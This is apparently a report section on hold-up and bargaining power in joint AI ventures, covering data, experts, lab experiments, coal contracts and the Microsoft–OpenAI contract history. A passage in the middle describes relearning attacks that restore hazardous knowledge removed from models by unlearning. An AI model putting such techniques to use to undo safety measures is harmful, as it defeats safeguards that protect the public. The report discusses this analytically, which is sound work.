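AI systems might make the experts that partners contribute less valuable by doing their work. Hiring data from 2026 shows this much more clearly for beginners than for experienced people. SignalFire (2026) found that hiring at 12 large technology companies was down from 2019 by 11 percent for engineers, 48 percent for designers, and about 65 percent for new graduates. At early-stage start-ups, hiring of new graduates was down about 76 percent, while hiring of engineers overall was up 7 percent. The most senior engineers now earn as much as or more than many directors.

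SignalFire attributes much of this to AI, which automates routine coding and makes experienced engineers more productive. Its figures can't separate AI's effect from that of the end of the 2022 hiring boom, and they count hires without measuring the value of anyone's work. Most of these engineers don't build AI models. But Nvidia was still willing to offer jobs to 109 Poolside staff in August 2026, when AI tools were already strong.

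A member that hopes to train young engineers by sending them to the project may find fewer places for them. A member that lends experienced people offers something scarcer, for now. Teams are also small. Poolside's chief executive said that fewer than 70 people built its model, so a project might need only a few specialists from each member. Members whose people it doesn't need would lose a source of influence.

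If AI does replace experts, the members that supply them lose bargaining power in two ways, even if no partner behaves badly. The other members can carry on without the experts, which raises *R*, and outside labs will pay less for them, which eventually lowers *S*.

AI could also tie experts more closely to the project. Suppose the project keeps its best model for internal use, and an engineer with that model does three times as much work as one without it. An engineer who goes home loses access to it, so part of the engineer's value becomes partner-specific. A member could reduce that loss by negotiating continued access to the model for its returning staff.

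### Data after training

An owner that contributes a dataset keeps a copy and can usually license it to someone else, so *S* changes little. The owner can withhold the data only until the project has trained a model on it. After that, *R* is higher because the others have the trained model, and getting the original files back doesn't help the owner much.

*S* generally holds up, with two exceptions. A model may answer the questions that customers used to buy the archive to answer, which lowers the archive's resale value. A secret set of test questions loses even more value. Once a model has trained on the questions, a good score on them is no longer evidence of ability, so the owner can no longer use the test on that model or any built from it.

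In principle, a departing member could ask the project to remove its data from the model. The reliable method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning tries to achieve the same result with less computation. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) defines it as a way for a model to erase particular data or behavior while staying generally useful.

A common unlearning technique adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the unwanted text worse, the reverse of ordinary training, which improves its predictions. The technique also keeps the model's answers on everything else close to what they were, since otherwise the damage would spread.

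Unlearning often appears to work until someone trains the model on even a small amount of the "forgotten" material, which can quickly bring the rest back. Researchers call this a relearning attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites a 2024 test by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88 percent of the knowledge returned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on models that researchers had made to forget hazardous information. The testers found unlearning no sturdier than ordinary safety training and concluded that both mostly hide knowledge without removing it.

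Newer unlearning methods prepare the model for such attacks. They search for the small change in the weights that would do most to restore the knowledge, and train the model so that the knowledge stays forgotten even after that change. This makes relearning harder, but it is not enough for a departing member, because the other members hold the weights, may have kept a sample of the data, and have a strong incentive to recover what they lost. The departing member probably could not tell if they did.

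Unlearning might be good enough if members can use the model only through the project's servers and an independent operator holds the weights, because then nobody with a motive to relearn the data has the access to do it. A member could also negotiate to have its data left out of the next model, which adds little expense if the project is going to train one anyway.

Sealed hardware can limit how often other members of a project use a dataset. Schlegel and Sun discuss "one-time programs", which run once and then delete their secrets. With such a program, a member could supply data for one agreed training run without the others ever holding a readable copy. The others would still keep the trained model, and so most of the dataset's value to them.

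### Archives and live data

A dataset's age at the time of the dispute matters more than its size. Suppose a member's data, at full value, adds 60 to the others' fallback (what they can achieve without the member), raising it from 20 to 80. An archive of old court rulings might lose 5 percent of its value in a year. A year after the member stops cooperating, the others' fallback is then 77, and the member, with its salvage value of 40, can expect 71.5. Current data, such as hospital records during an epidemic, might lose 80 percent over the same year. The others' fallback is then 32, and the member can expect 94.

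The percentages are hypothetical, but archives and live data do give their owners different bargaining power. The owner of an archive has bargaining power only before delivery, so it should settle the price and its voting rights by then. The owner of live data can bargain again at each delivery, with power that depends on what the next batch is worth and lasts only until the other partners find another source. People who rate a model's answers also supply live data, because a new model makes new kinds of mistakes and so needs new ratings.

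Some owners can make an archive more like live data. A national library might supply one century of texts for each model, or license its collection for one generation of models at a time. Such a license works only if the project trains each new model from scratch. If the project trains the new model on the old one's answers, some of what the old model learned from the library will carry over without another license.

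### Stranded, transferred or continuing

The table classes each contribution by its usual effect on a member that leaves. Contributions of hardware appear for comparison.

| Contribution | Member's fallback, *S* | Others' fallback, *R* | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chips, or a site too large for other tenants | Falls | Little change | Stranded |
| New chips each year | Little change | Falls when supplies stop | Continuing |
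| Researchers who return home | Little change | Rises by what they taught | Transferred |
| Researchers whom other members hire | Falls | Rises | Stranded and transferred |
| Researchers bound by another member's secrecy rules | Falls in part | Rises by what they taught | Partly stranded, and transferred |
| Know-how, taught once | Little change, then ages | Rises, then ages | Transferred, for a year or so |
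| A team that keeps finding new methods | Little change | Falls when the team leaves | Continuing |
| An archive, after training | Little change | Rises for years | Transferred |
| Secret test questions, after training | Falls | Little change | Stranded |
| Live data | Little change | Falls when deliveries stop | Continuing |

A team can move from one class to another while the agreement stays the same. As long as its members keep producing new methods and remain government employees, the other parties depend on the team. If those parties then hire its five best people, the government may lose its most valuable contribution within a few months.

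## Experiments and contract records: what happens to those who invest first

The bargaining formulas predict that partners will press a member for better terms once it has spent money it can't recover. Economists have tested this by giving people money to invest and watching what their partners do. Company contracts involve far larger sums, but they mostly show how investors protected themselves in advance and only occasionally how their partners later treated them.

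### An experiment with 60 kronor

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) paired 206 business and economics students at the Stockholm School of Economics. One student in each pair could invest 60 Swedish kronor, then worth between $7 and $8, to produce 100 kronor. The other student, the buyer, then proposed how to divide the 100. If the investor refused, both got nothing and the investor lost the 60. Each pair played once, and nobody knew who their partner was.

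Many students invested, especially when one member of the pair could first send the other a written message. If both had cared only about money, the investor would have accepted any positive offer, so the buyer would have offered almost nothing, and the investor, expecting this, would not have invested.

| Who could send a message | Students who invested | Average offer to the investor (kronor) | Investor's average profit (kronor) |
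|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for selfish players | None | Almost 0 | About −60 |
| Nobody | 14 of 40 (35%) | 49 | −13 |
| The investor | 21 of 33 (64%) | 63 | −6 |
| The buyer | 16 of 30 (53%) | 70 | +9 |

With equal bargaining power, the surplus formula gives the investor 80 if the two agree before the money is spent and 50 if they agree afterwards. Without messages, the average offer was close to 50, although only the buyer could propose a split and could have tried to keep much more. When buyers could write first, the average offer was 70, two thirds of the way from 50 to 80. The samples are small, and chance could explain why more students invested after hearing from the buyer, but probably not why the offers were higher.

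Individual offers varied widely around the averages. Without messages, four of the 14 buyers offered 80, which splits the profit equally, and five offered 20 or less. Investors refused three of the five low offers.

### Why promises worked better than threats

Ten of the 16 students who invested after a buyer's message had received an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept their word. Threats were much less effective. Nine investors wrote that they would refuse anything below a stated amount, but five buyers offered less anyway, and only one of those five investors carried out the threat. One investor who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 kronor accepted 30.

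Ellingsen and Johannesson explain this with a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. When a buyer keeps one more krona, the investor gets one less, so the gap between them grows by two. A buyer who finds each krona of that gap as bad as losing more than half a krona will therefore offer an equal split of the profit. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that about 40 percent of people feel this strongly, and that about 30 percent don't mind being ahead at all.

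This is not enough to make investing profitable. Even if selfish buyers offered nothing and all the others offered a fair 80, three in four buyers would have to be fair for the investor to get back 60 on average. With 30 percent of buyers selfish, the investor would lose money on average, as the students who invested without messages did.

Promises help because people also dislike breaking their word. Suppose each krona of inequality bothers a buyer as much as losing a quarter of a krona. Keeping an extra krona instead of paying it to the seller widens the gap between them by two kronor, so it is worth only half a krona to the buyer. If breaking a promise would feel as bad as losing 15 kronor, the buyer will keep a promise to pay up to 30 kronor more than they would otherwise have offered.

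The same dislike of inequality has the opposite effect on the investor, who is behind. An investor who minds each krona of the gap as much as losing half a krona values an extra krona at two, because it also narrows the gap. The same reluctance to go back on one's word then makes a threat to refuse credible for only 7.5 kronor more. A member of a joint project should therefore get a specific promise before it spends anything, rather than rely on threatening to walk out afterwards.

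### Contracts that the parties can reopen

The Stockholm students had no contracts. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested several kinds of contract with 960 participants. Participants acting as sellers could make an investment that benefited only the buyer, like the expert checks on the dataset in the earlier example. Yao and colleagues later ran similar games with pairs of AI agents and included some of the human results for comparison.

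| Contract | Standard prediction | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price, with automatic sale | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option: the buyer may buy at a set price, and otherwise there is no sale | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| The same option, but the two can renegotiate | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

The fixed price did worse than no contract. A buyer who must pay a set price can't reward a seller for investing, and perhaps some sellers had been relying on this. An option that the buyer could not renegotiate worked best. When renegotiation was possible, people still invested about two thirds of the time, although in theory the option is then worthless. One likely reason is that buyers treated the option price as a kind of promise.

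The AI agents behaved as the theory predicts. Yao and colleagues also tried a non-binding price, and their agents still didn't invest. A government that lets AI agents negotiate for it, with instructions to maximize its gains, probably shouldn't expect the restraint that human buyers showed.

### Outside options in the laboratory

Theorists disagree about whether a fallback always improves an investor's share or does so only when it beats the deal on offer. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments*, compared the two cases. If the fallback always counts, raising it by a fixed amount should not change how much a person invests, because each extra unit of investment earns the same as before. If it is an outside option, which counts only when it beats the deal, raising it can reduce investment, because the investor may end up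 receiving the fallback however much they put in.

Investment varied between the cases roughly as the theory predicted, but people invested more than predicted in every case. The researchers attribute the excess to reciprocity, since buyers tended to reward investors who had put in more.

The buyer can also have a fallback. If it is good enough to determine what the buyer receives, the investor keeps the whole gain from investing, as the skipper did when the chef owned the yacht. In theory, this should solve the hold-up problem. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) tested the idea and found that people still invested too little. But when the buyer's fallback was too poor to matter, hold-up did less harm than predicted. Real bargaining seems to be less sensitive to fallbacks than the theory predicts.

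The generosity in these results may depend on how players got their positions. Erlei and Siemer (2014), in *Endogenous Property Rights in a Hold-up Experiment*, repeated the 2001 experiment and added versions in which players bid for the assets at auction. They conclude that the original findings depended heavily on the experimenters assigning ownership. Members of a joint AI project negotiate over who will own the chips and the sites, so the auction versions are the closer comparison.

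Experiments fairly consistently find underinvestment. Erlei and Ross list 11 experiments on the hold-up problem and report that most of them largely confirm it. One of these, Hackett's (1994) *Is Relational Exchange Possible in the Absence of Reputations and Repeated Contact?*, studied investment together with later bargaining over a surplus that random events had changed, as they surely would in an AI project.

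People may hesitate to invest first more because they dislike risk than because they fear their partner. In the experiment *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, risk aversion explained most people's reluctance to enter a deal that would leave them dependent on someone, and they were also reluctant when the risk was purely random. Only about a quarter were more reluctant than risk aversion would explain. This suggests that a guarantee against loss, such as a minimum resale value for a data center, would reassure most investors whatever they think of their partners' character.

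### From students to governments

How students play for $8 is weak evidence of how governments would act when spending billions. The Stockholm students could not lose their own money, because their participation fee covered the 60 kronor. The experiments also leave out most of what restrains real partners. Governments know each other and expect to deal again, so breaking a promise hurts them more than it hurt an anonymous student.

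Other differences make governments less trustworthy than the students. The students had to keep their promises themselves, and felt uncomfortable when they broke them. A minister who promises a partner a share in decisions may have left office by the time a dispute arises, and the successor may feel free to revise the terms. Negotiators who take advantage of a partner can also tell themselves they are doing their duty to their own citizens, which probably makes them less inclined to be fair.

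The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. They support the claims that people invest too little without protection, that some partners take nearly everything, and that a specific promise increases the investor's share. They can't show whether a government that has built a data center would lose 5 percent or 50 percent of its expected return.

### How long coal contracts ran

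The best-known evidence from real contracts comes from power plants and their coal mines. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) used 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities to estimate how the contract length agreed at signing varied with measures of how much the two sides depended on each other. Onofri (2008) summarizes the results in *Testing Williamson's Theory on Transaction-Specific Governance Structures*.

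| Comparison | Kind of specificity | Difference in contract length |
|---|---|---|
| Plants at the mouth of a mine, against other plants | Site | About 12 years longer |
| Western states, against eastern states | Physical | About 11 years longer |
| Each additional million tons of coal | Dedicated capacity | About 13 years longer |

A power plant next to a coal mine burns that mine's coal, so neither side can easily replace the other. In the West, coal varies more from place to place, mines are farther apart and there are fewer ways to transport the coal, so a plant built for one mine's coal has fewer alternatives. The estimated effect of quantity on contract length can't hold for the largest contracts, since it implies that five million extra tons would add 65 years.

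The sample may also understate the effect of dependence on these relationships, because some of the most dependent plants owned their mines and so had no contract to study. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) cites earlier work by Joskow showing that plants at the mouth of a mine were six times as likely as others to own coal mines.

Natural gas contracts follow the same pattern. Onofri describes a study of 245 contracts, which tended to be shorter in gas fields with more producers and pipelines, and so more possible partners.

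### What happened when prices fell

The length of a contract reflects what the parties feared when they signed it. Joskow also studied how buyers treated coal suppliers that had already dug their mines when prices fell. Of 158 contracts whose pricing method was clear, 78 percent set a base price and adjusted it with a formula based on costs such as labor and materials. According to Crocker and Masten, these prices stayed fairly close to market prices during the 1970s. In the early 1980s, demand for coal fell and market prices dropped, but the formulas kept contract prices high.

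The utilities then had a strong reason to demand lower prices. Some contracts were reopened, not always willingly, but most survived intact, perhaps because suppliers could go to court. The bargaining formulas, which leave out courts and reputation, would have predicted widespread price cuts. A government that builds for an international project has weaker courts to rely on, so it should expect less protection from the same contract wording.

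In cable television, the customer was the dependent side. American cities often awarded a single company the right to lay cables and could not easily replace it afterwards. Oakland's award in 1970 led to disputes over price, quality and timing. But Crocker and Masten report that Robin Prager, who studied 92 Massachusetts communities, found that winning companies did not systematically go back on their agreements. In Prager's survey of 221 communities nationwide, a substantial number reported problems, though Prager did not think opportunism was severe. Communities were happier with companies that ran many cable systems, which had more reputation to lose.

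Buyers also protect suppliers by owning the most specialized equipment themselves. In a sample of 54 investments in special tooling and test equipment for US defense contracts, the government kept ownership in all but seven. General Motors also protected Fisher Body by owning the tools and dies.

### Contracts for AI computing

Large customers usually rent AI computing on take-or-pay terms, and many also pay part of the price in advance. Both arrangements protect the owner of the machines, who has to buy them before receiving most of the rent.

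Suppose a customer signs a four-year contract for $100 million, pays $20 million at the start, and owes $25 million a year, with the advance credited against the last payments. After one year it still owes $55 million for three more years of computing. If rents have fallen by 30 percent, it could get the same three years elsewhere for $52.5 million, so it gains by walking away, unless a court or concern for its reputation stops it. If they have fallen by 20 percent, it would pay $60 million elsewhere, so it stays.

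The advance protects the owner against a fall in rents of up to 27 percent after one year, 40 percent after two and 80 percent after three. If the advance instead reduced every payment equally, the protection would stay at 20 percent. Neither version would have fully protected the owner against the collapse in H100 rents in 2024 and 2025. When rents fall that far, the owner has to rely on the take-or-pay clause and the customer's ability to pay.

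Take-or-pay clauses should be stricter when the owner would have trouble finding another customer. Crocker and Masten explain that in natural gas contracts these clauses give the buyer an incentive to refuse delivery only when refusal makes sense for both sides jointly. If the owner of a chip cluster could rent it to someone else at 60 percent of the contract price, a 40 percent payment from the original customer would cover the loss. A customer that must pay 100 percent either has a contract for capacity nobody else would want or had little bargaining power when it signed. It can recover some of that payment if the contract lets it sublet.

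The deals described earlier partly fit Joskow's pattern. The oversized Hyperion campus came with long leases and a guaranteed minimum value, while SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Such short notice is easier for the owner to accept because the chips are standard and other customers want them.

The timing of prepayments suggests that scarcity, rather than customer-specific investment, drove them. Smaller AI developers began agreeing to pay larger advances during the shortage of early 2026, although the chips were no more specific to any customer than they had been the previous autumn. The developers probably feared they would otherwise get no chips. If the oversupply reported in late November lasts, advances should shrink again, even though the chips haven't changed.

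Prepayment also makes the customer dependent on the owner. In the example, after a year the owner still holds $20 million for computing it hasn't delivered. If the owner goes bankrupt, the customer may lose that money as well as its access to the chips.

### Other reasons for long contracts

Scarcity affects other markets in the same way. Onofri's own study covers 27 electricity contracts that California signed during its electricity crisis, with an average length of nearly nine years. Contracts that called for more relationship-specific investment ran longer, as Williamson's theory predicts, and 17 of the 27 provided for new power plants. But the state was buying in an emergency, when a buyer may agree to a long contract even if the seller has many other customers.

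Buyers can also accept stricter terms in place of a higher price. American regulators once capped the price of natural gas at the wellhead, so pipelines competed for gas by offering producers better terms. Crocker and Masten report an estimate that the caps raised the take-or-pay share, the part of the contracted amount the buyer must pay for even if it doesn't take the gas, by an average of six percentage points. An AI developer that can't win scarce chips on price alone might likewise offer a longer commitment or a larger advance.

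Some buyers sign long contracts to avoid price swings. The article *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* describes work by the economist Jha, who found that plants facing less predictable market prices signed longer contracts and paid more for their coal. Buying everything on the open market would have saved them $2.9 billion a year on average. Jha concludes that both risk aversion and relationship-specific investment matter.

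The average American coal contract also shortened, from around 14 years in the early 1980s to eight in the 1990s, according to figures cited by Kosnik and Lange (2009). No power plant moved away from its mine in that time, though some may have gained better transport and so more possible suppliers.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A utility may build beside a mine because it already expects a long contract, in which case the contract is a cause of the investment as well as a result of it. The dissertation *Pricing Arrangements in US Coal Supply Contracts* raises this problem. Onofri reports that Stéphane Saussier tried to correct for it in a study of French coal transport contracts and still found that larger specific investments went with longer contracts.

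Comparing contracts signed at the same time would remove much of the effect of scarcity. If customers in one quarter agreed to longer terms for custom chips than for standard Nvidia chips, the difference would be better evidence of dependence than the length of either contract alone. The comparison would still leave out members that thought the risk too great and never signed.

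## Company case study: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated their contract several times since 2019, so readers can follow the terms as each side's alternatives changed. Microsoft supplied money and computing power, and OpenAI supplied AI models. Many of their private emails became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accuses the organization of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents. They give a partial picture because Musk's side chose them to support its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

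### Before 2019

In 2016 OpenAI was a nonprofit lab that ran its research on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which sold it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When the contract came up for renewal, Sam Altman disliked the conditions Amazon wanted and negotiated $50 million of donated computing from Microsoft instead. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft thought this was far too expensive, so OpenAI went to Google.

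OpenAI could easily switch cloud providers because they offered much the same service. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs." The downside he saw in a split was bad publicity if OpenAI returned to Amazon.

### The 2019 bargain

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and the two companies would build supercomputers together (Microsoft, 2019). Some of the money might come back to Microsoft as payments for computing (Fortune, 2019).

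OpenAI planned to license only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system with expert ability in more fields than any one person. It had no obligation to license any particular technology. Major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure, needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it had a veto.

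Microsoft and OpenAI each had a reason to commit. Scott had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought OpenAI's approach was more promising. According to Quartz (2026), Nadella later testified that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had few possible backers, though it could have used several cloud providers.

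### How each side became dependent, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft took an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 and in March 2021 agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. During the investment talks, Altman wrote that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" to make Microsoft commercially successful. In 2022 he told employees that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales staff.

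Paying in stages protected Microsoft, as Pitchford and Snyder's theory of installments would suggest. In their theory, the installments shrink over time, but Microsoft's grew from $1 billion to $2 billion to $10 billion. Microsoft's payments better fit their contrasting case, in which an investor gains more collateral with each payment, because Microsoft was acquiring rights to the models as it invested.

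Microsoft's investment was also hard to reverse. Nadella testified that it was a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and its own AI teams went short of computing power. In an April 2022 email reported by GeekWire, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft grew at IBM's expense. Nadella's protection was access to OpenAI's intellectual property, which would let Microsoft carry on if the two companies fell out.

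The $10 billion investment followed in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI could serve 6 million daily users at the time and had turned away 50 million people. It needed more computing power immediately, and its exclusivity agreement required it to get that from Microsoft.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and gave Microsoft only a few minutes' warning. Over that weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire OpenAI's staff, many of whom were threatening to resign. It estimated that matching their pay and promised shares would cost about $25 billion. With those people and its license, Microsoft would have had a good fallback, and OpenAI would have kept very little. Nadella still called the plan one of several "bad choices," and thought the worst outcome would be for the staff to join competitors.

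Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors while he was negotiating his return. Nadella objected to two people because of their links to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined. He testified that the board could have ignored him, and it probably could have, but Microsoft was then the most likely new employer of OpenAI's staff.

### 2025: looser exclusivity, and a veto

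In January 2025 Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity became a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier only after giving Microsoft the chance to provide the capacity. OpenAI could also build more of its own capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft (2025) stressed that the rest of the contract would run through 2030. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, stayed exclusive to Azure.

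OpenAI then wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The 2019 agreement required Microsoft's approval for this change. A funding round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, depended on finishing it by the end of the year, so Microsoft could wait longer than OpenAI could.

Much of the argument was about OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated it at $122 to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. Microsoft's side probably preferred the lower figure because Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares. A $100 billion claim, for example, would convert to 28 percent of the company at Goldman's value and at least 56 percent at Morgan Stanley's.

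In September, Microsoft and OpenAI settled on a 32.5 percent stake for Microsoft, which the SoftBank round diluted to about 27 percent. OpenAI (2025) valued the stake at $135 billion when the deal closed on October 28. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept its exclusive license and Azure's exclusivity over the API until AGI, and extended its rights to models and products through 2032. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal and let OpenAI offer products other than the API on any cloud.

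Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had reached AGI. After October 2025, an independent panel had to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's license also covered models made after AGI. The old clause kept the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control, so this change is the closest these contracts come to a dispute over what the AI is for. OpenAI gave up the clause when it needed Microsoft's consent, as the bargaining theory would predict. But OpenAI's managers may not have minded much, because they were trying to make the company easier to invest in.

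### Amazon, and the amendment of April 2026

Six days after the October deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. In February 2026 it expanded that contract by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $35 billion of that subject to certain conditions (OpenAI, 2026). AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, which would in turn tie some of OpenAI's software to Amazon.

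Amazon's investment was part of a $110 billion round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI now had another backer of Microsoft's size with its own cloud business.

The Amazon deal tested a gap in the Microsoft contract. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that in a stateless service, a model treats each request separately. The service OpenAI and Amazon planned would instead keep an agent's memory, tools and permissions between requests. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that stateless access remained exclusive to Azure, even when it resulted from work with Amazon. But a service with memory still has to send requests to a model, so the two companies could have disagreed in good faith about where the exclusive part ended. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft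 was considering legal action, according to a timeline on index.vn.

On April 27 they amended the contract instead. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same terms.

| Subject | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive until AGI, with rights through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure, other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, usually on Azure first |
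| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030 whatever its technical progress, up to a cap |

The companies did not publish the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relays the $38 billion figure from a single unnamed source. Without a cap, OpenAI's 20 percent revenue share could have cost it as much as $135 billion through 2030, according to The Information, so the cap could save it up to $97 billion.

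Microsoft got some of this back. If it owns 27 percent of OpenAI, up to $26 billion of the saving belongs to it as a shareholder, before tax. The payments to Microsoft also no longer stop at AGI. Assuming the cap is certain to be reached, and ignoring timing, the new payments are worth as much as the old ones if Microsoft had expected to collect only 28 percent of the $135 billion. To expect that little, Microsoft would have to have been fairly pessimistic about OpenAI's growth or expected AGI soon.

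Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped making its own payments to OpenAI. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft got the worse side of the trade. Its shares fell about 3 percent that day, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

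### Since the amendment

The public terms do not appear to have changed again by November 2026, but the two companies now do more business with each other than ever. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June, and OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) put revenue from OpenAI in the next quarter at $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

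OpenAI, which investors value at $852 billion, has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Reuters had noted that the cap could make OpenAI easier to sell to public investors. Microsoft has released its own advanced models, as Sweezy (2026) describes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

### Whose dependence fell

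The table lists what each side had committed just before each bargain, and what it could have done without the other.

| Date | Microsoft's commitments | Microsoft's alternatives | OpenAI's commitments | OpenAI's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Some donated computing | Build its own models | Very little | Other clouds, but few investors |
| January 2023 | $3 billion, and scarce chips | Its license, with weaker models of its own | Its services, built on Azure | Few, because of exclusivity |
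| January 2025 | $13 billion, partly paid | Its license and its own teams | Its main products, on Azure | New data centers, if Microsoft agreed |
| October 2025 | Most of the $13 billion | Withhold consent and wait | Funding that needed Microsoft's consent | Other clouds, but no restructuring |
| April 2026 | The $13 billion, and capacity for OpenAI's orders | Anthropic, its own models, or a lawsuit | $250 billion to Azure and $138 billion to AWS | Amazon's money and computing |

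OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft has fallen more clearly than Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on one computing provider three years earlier and now had many. Microsoft depends less on OpenAI for models, since it can offer Anthropic's and its own, but more on OpenAI as a customer.

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. If Microsoft builds data centers to fill those orders, it will own a great deal of what Williamson called dedicated capacity. An analysis reported by Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, suggests that Microsoft's AI business is especially dependent on OpenAI.

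Microsoft's cash investment left it less vulnerable than the simple model predicts. It had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), and had a stake worth more than eleven times as much. Microsoft could not sell such a large stake quickly, but OpenAI could hardly bargain down its value. The investment was like the standard chip in the earlier examples, except that its price had risen.

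### Did the terms follow the bargaining model?

The direction of these changes fits the surplus formula. OpenAI accepted exclusivity and a veto when it had few other backers, and exclusivity loosened at each step as its alternatives improved. Microsoft's strongest gains in 2025 came when OpenAI urgently needed its consent. In April 2026, OpenAI could use Amazon's money and machines while it negotiated with Microsoft. Under the formula, OpenAI's fallback should therefore have counted in full, and the new terms favored OpenAI.

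Outsiders cannot check the size of these shifts because they don't know what either company expected to earn alone. The case is also a weak test of a model that predicts only the direction of change, because so much changed in OpenAI's favor at once.

The amendment may not have been a hold-up. OpenAI was worth more if it could sell on every cloud, and Microsoft owned more than a quarter of it, so the exclusive license was probably costing the two companies together more than it earned them. If so, Microsoft sold back a right that had become wasteful, and they bargained over the price.

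### Other explanations

OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In the surplus formula, growth alone barely changes how the parties divide the return, so it may not be enough to explain the changes. Suppose the partnership returns 200, and OpenAI could earn 60 alone and Microsoft 40. With equal bargaining power, OpenAI gets 110, or 55 percent. If the return doubles and nothing else changes, OpenAI gets 210, or about 53 percent. If the amount OpenAI could earn alone also rises to 200, it gets 280, or 70 percent.

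OpenAI's growth mattered mainly because it attracted Amazon and other investors, but it could also have strained the contract directly. A 20 percent share of revenue is $400 million a year when revenue is $2 billion and $4 billion when it is $20 billion, so OpenAI had ten times as much to gain from reopening the contract. Klein's theory of the self-enforcing range predicts this kind of strain when payments are set as a percentage and returns are unexpectedly high. A cap on the payments is the natural remedy.

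Microsoft's shortage of capacity explains the January 2025 change quite well, since a company that can't supply everything its partner wants gives up little by letting others supply the rest. It explains the April 2026 change less well, because the main concession then was over who could sell OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Microsoft was turning off capacity it had rented from Oracle, after declining to renew the contract. This suggests that Microsoft was no longer taking all the capacity it could find, though one expired contract doesn't prove that the shortage was over.

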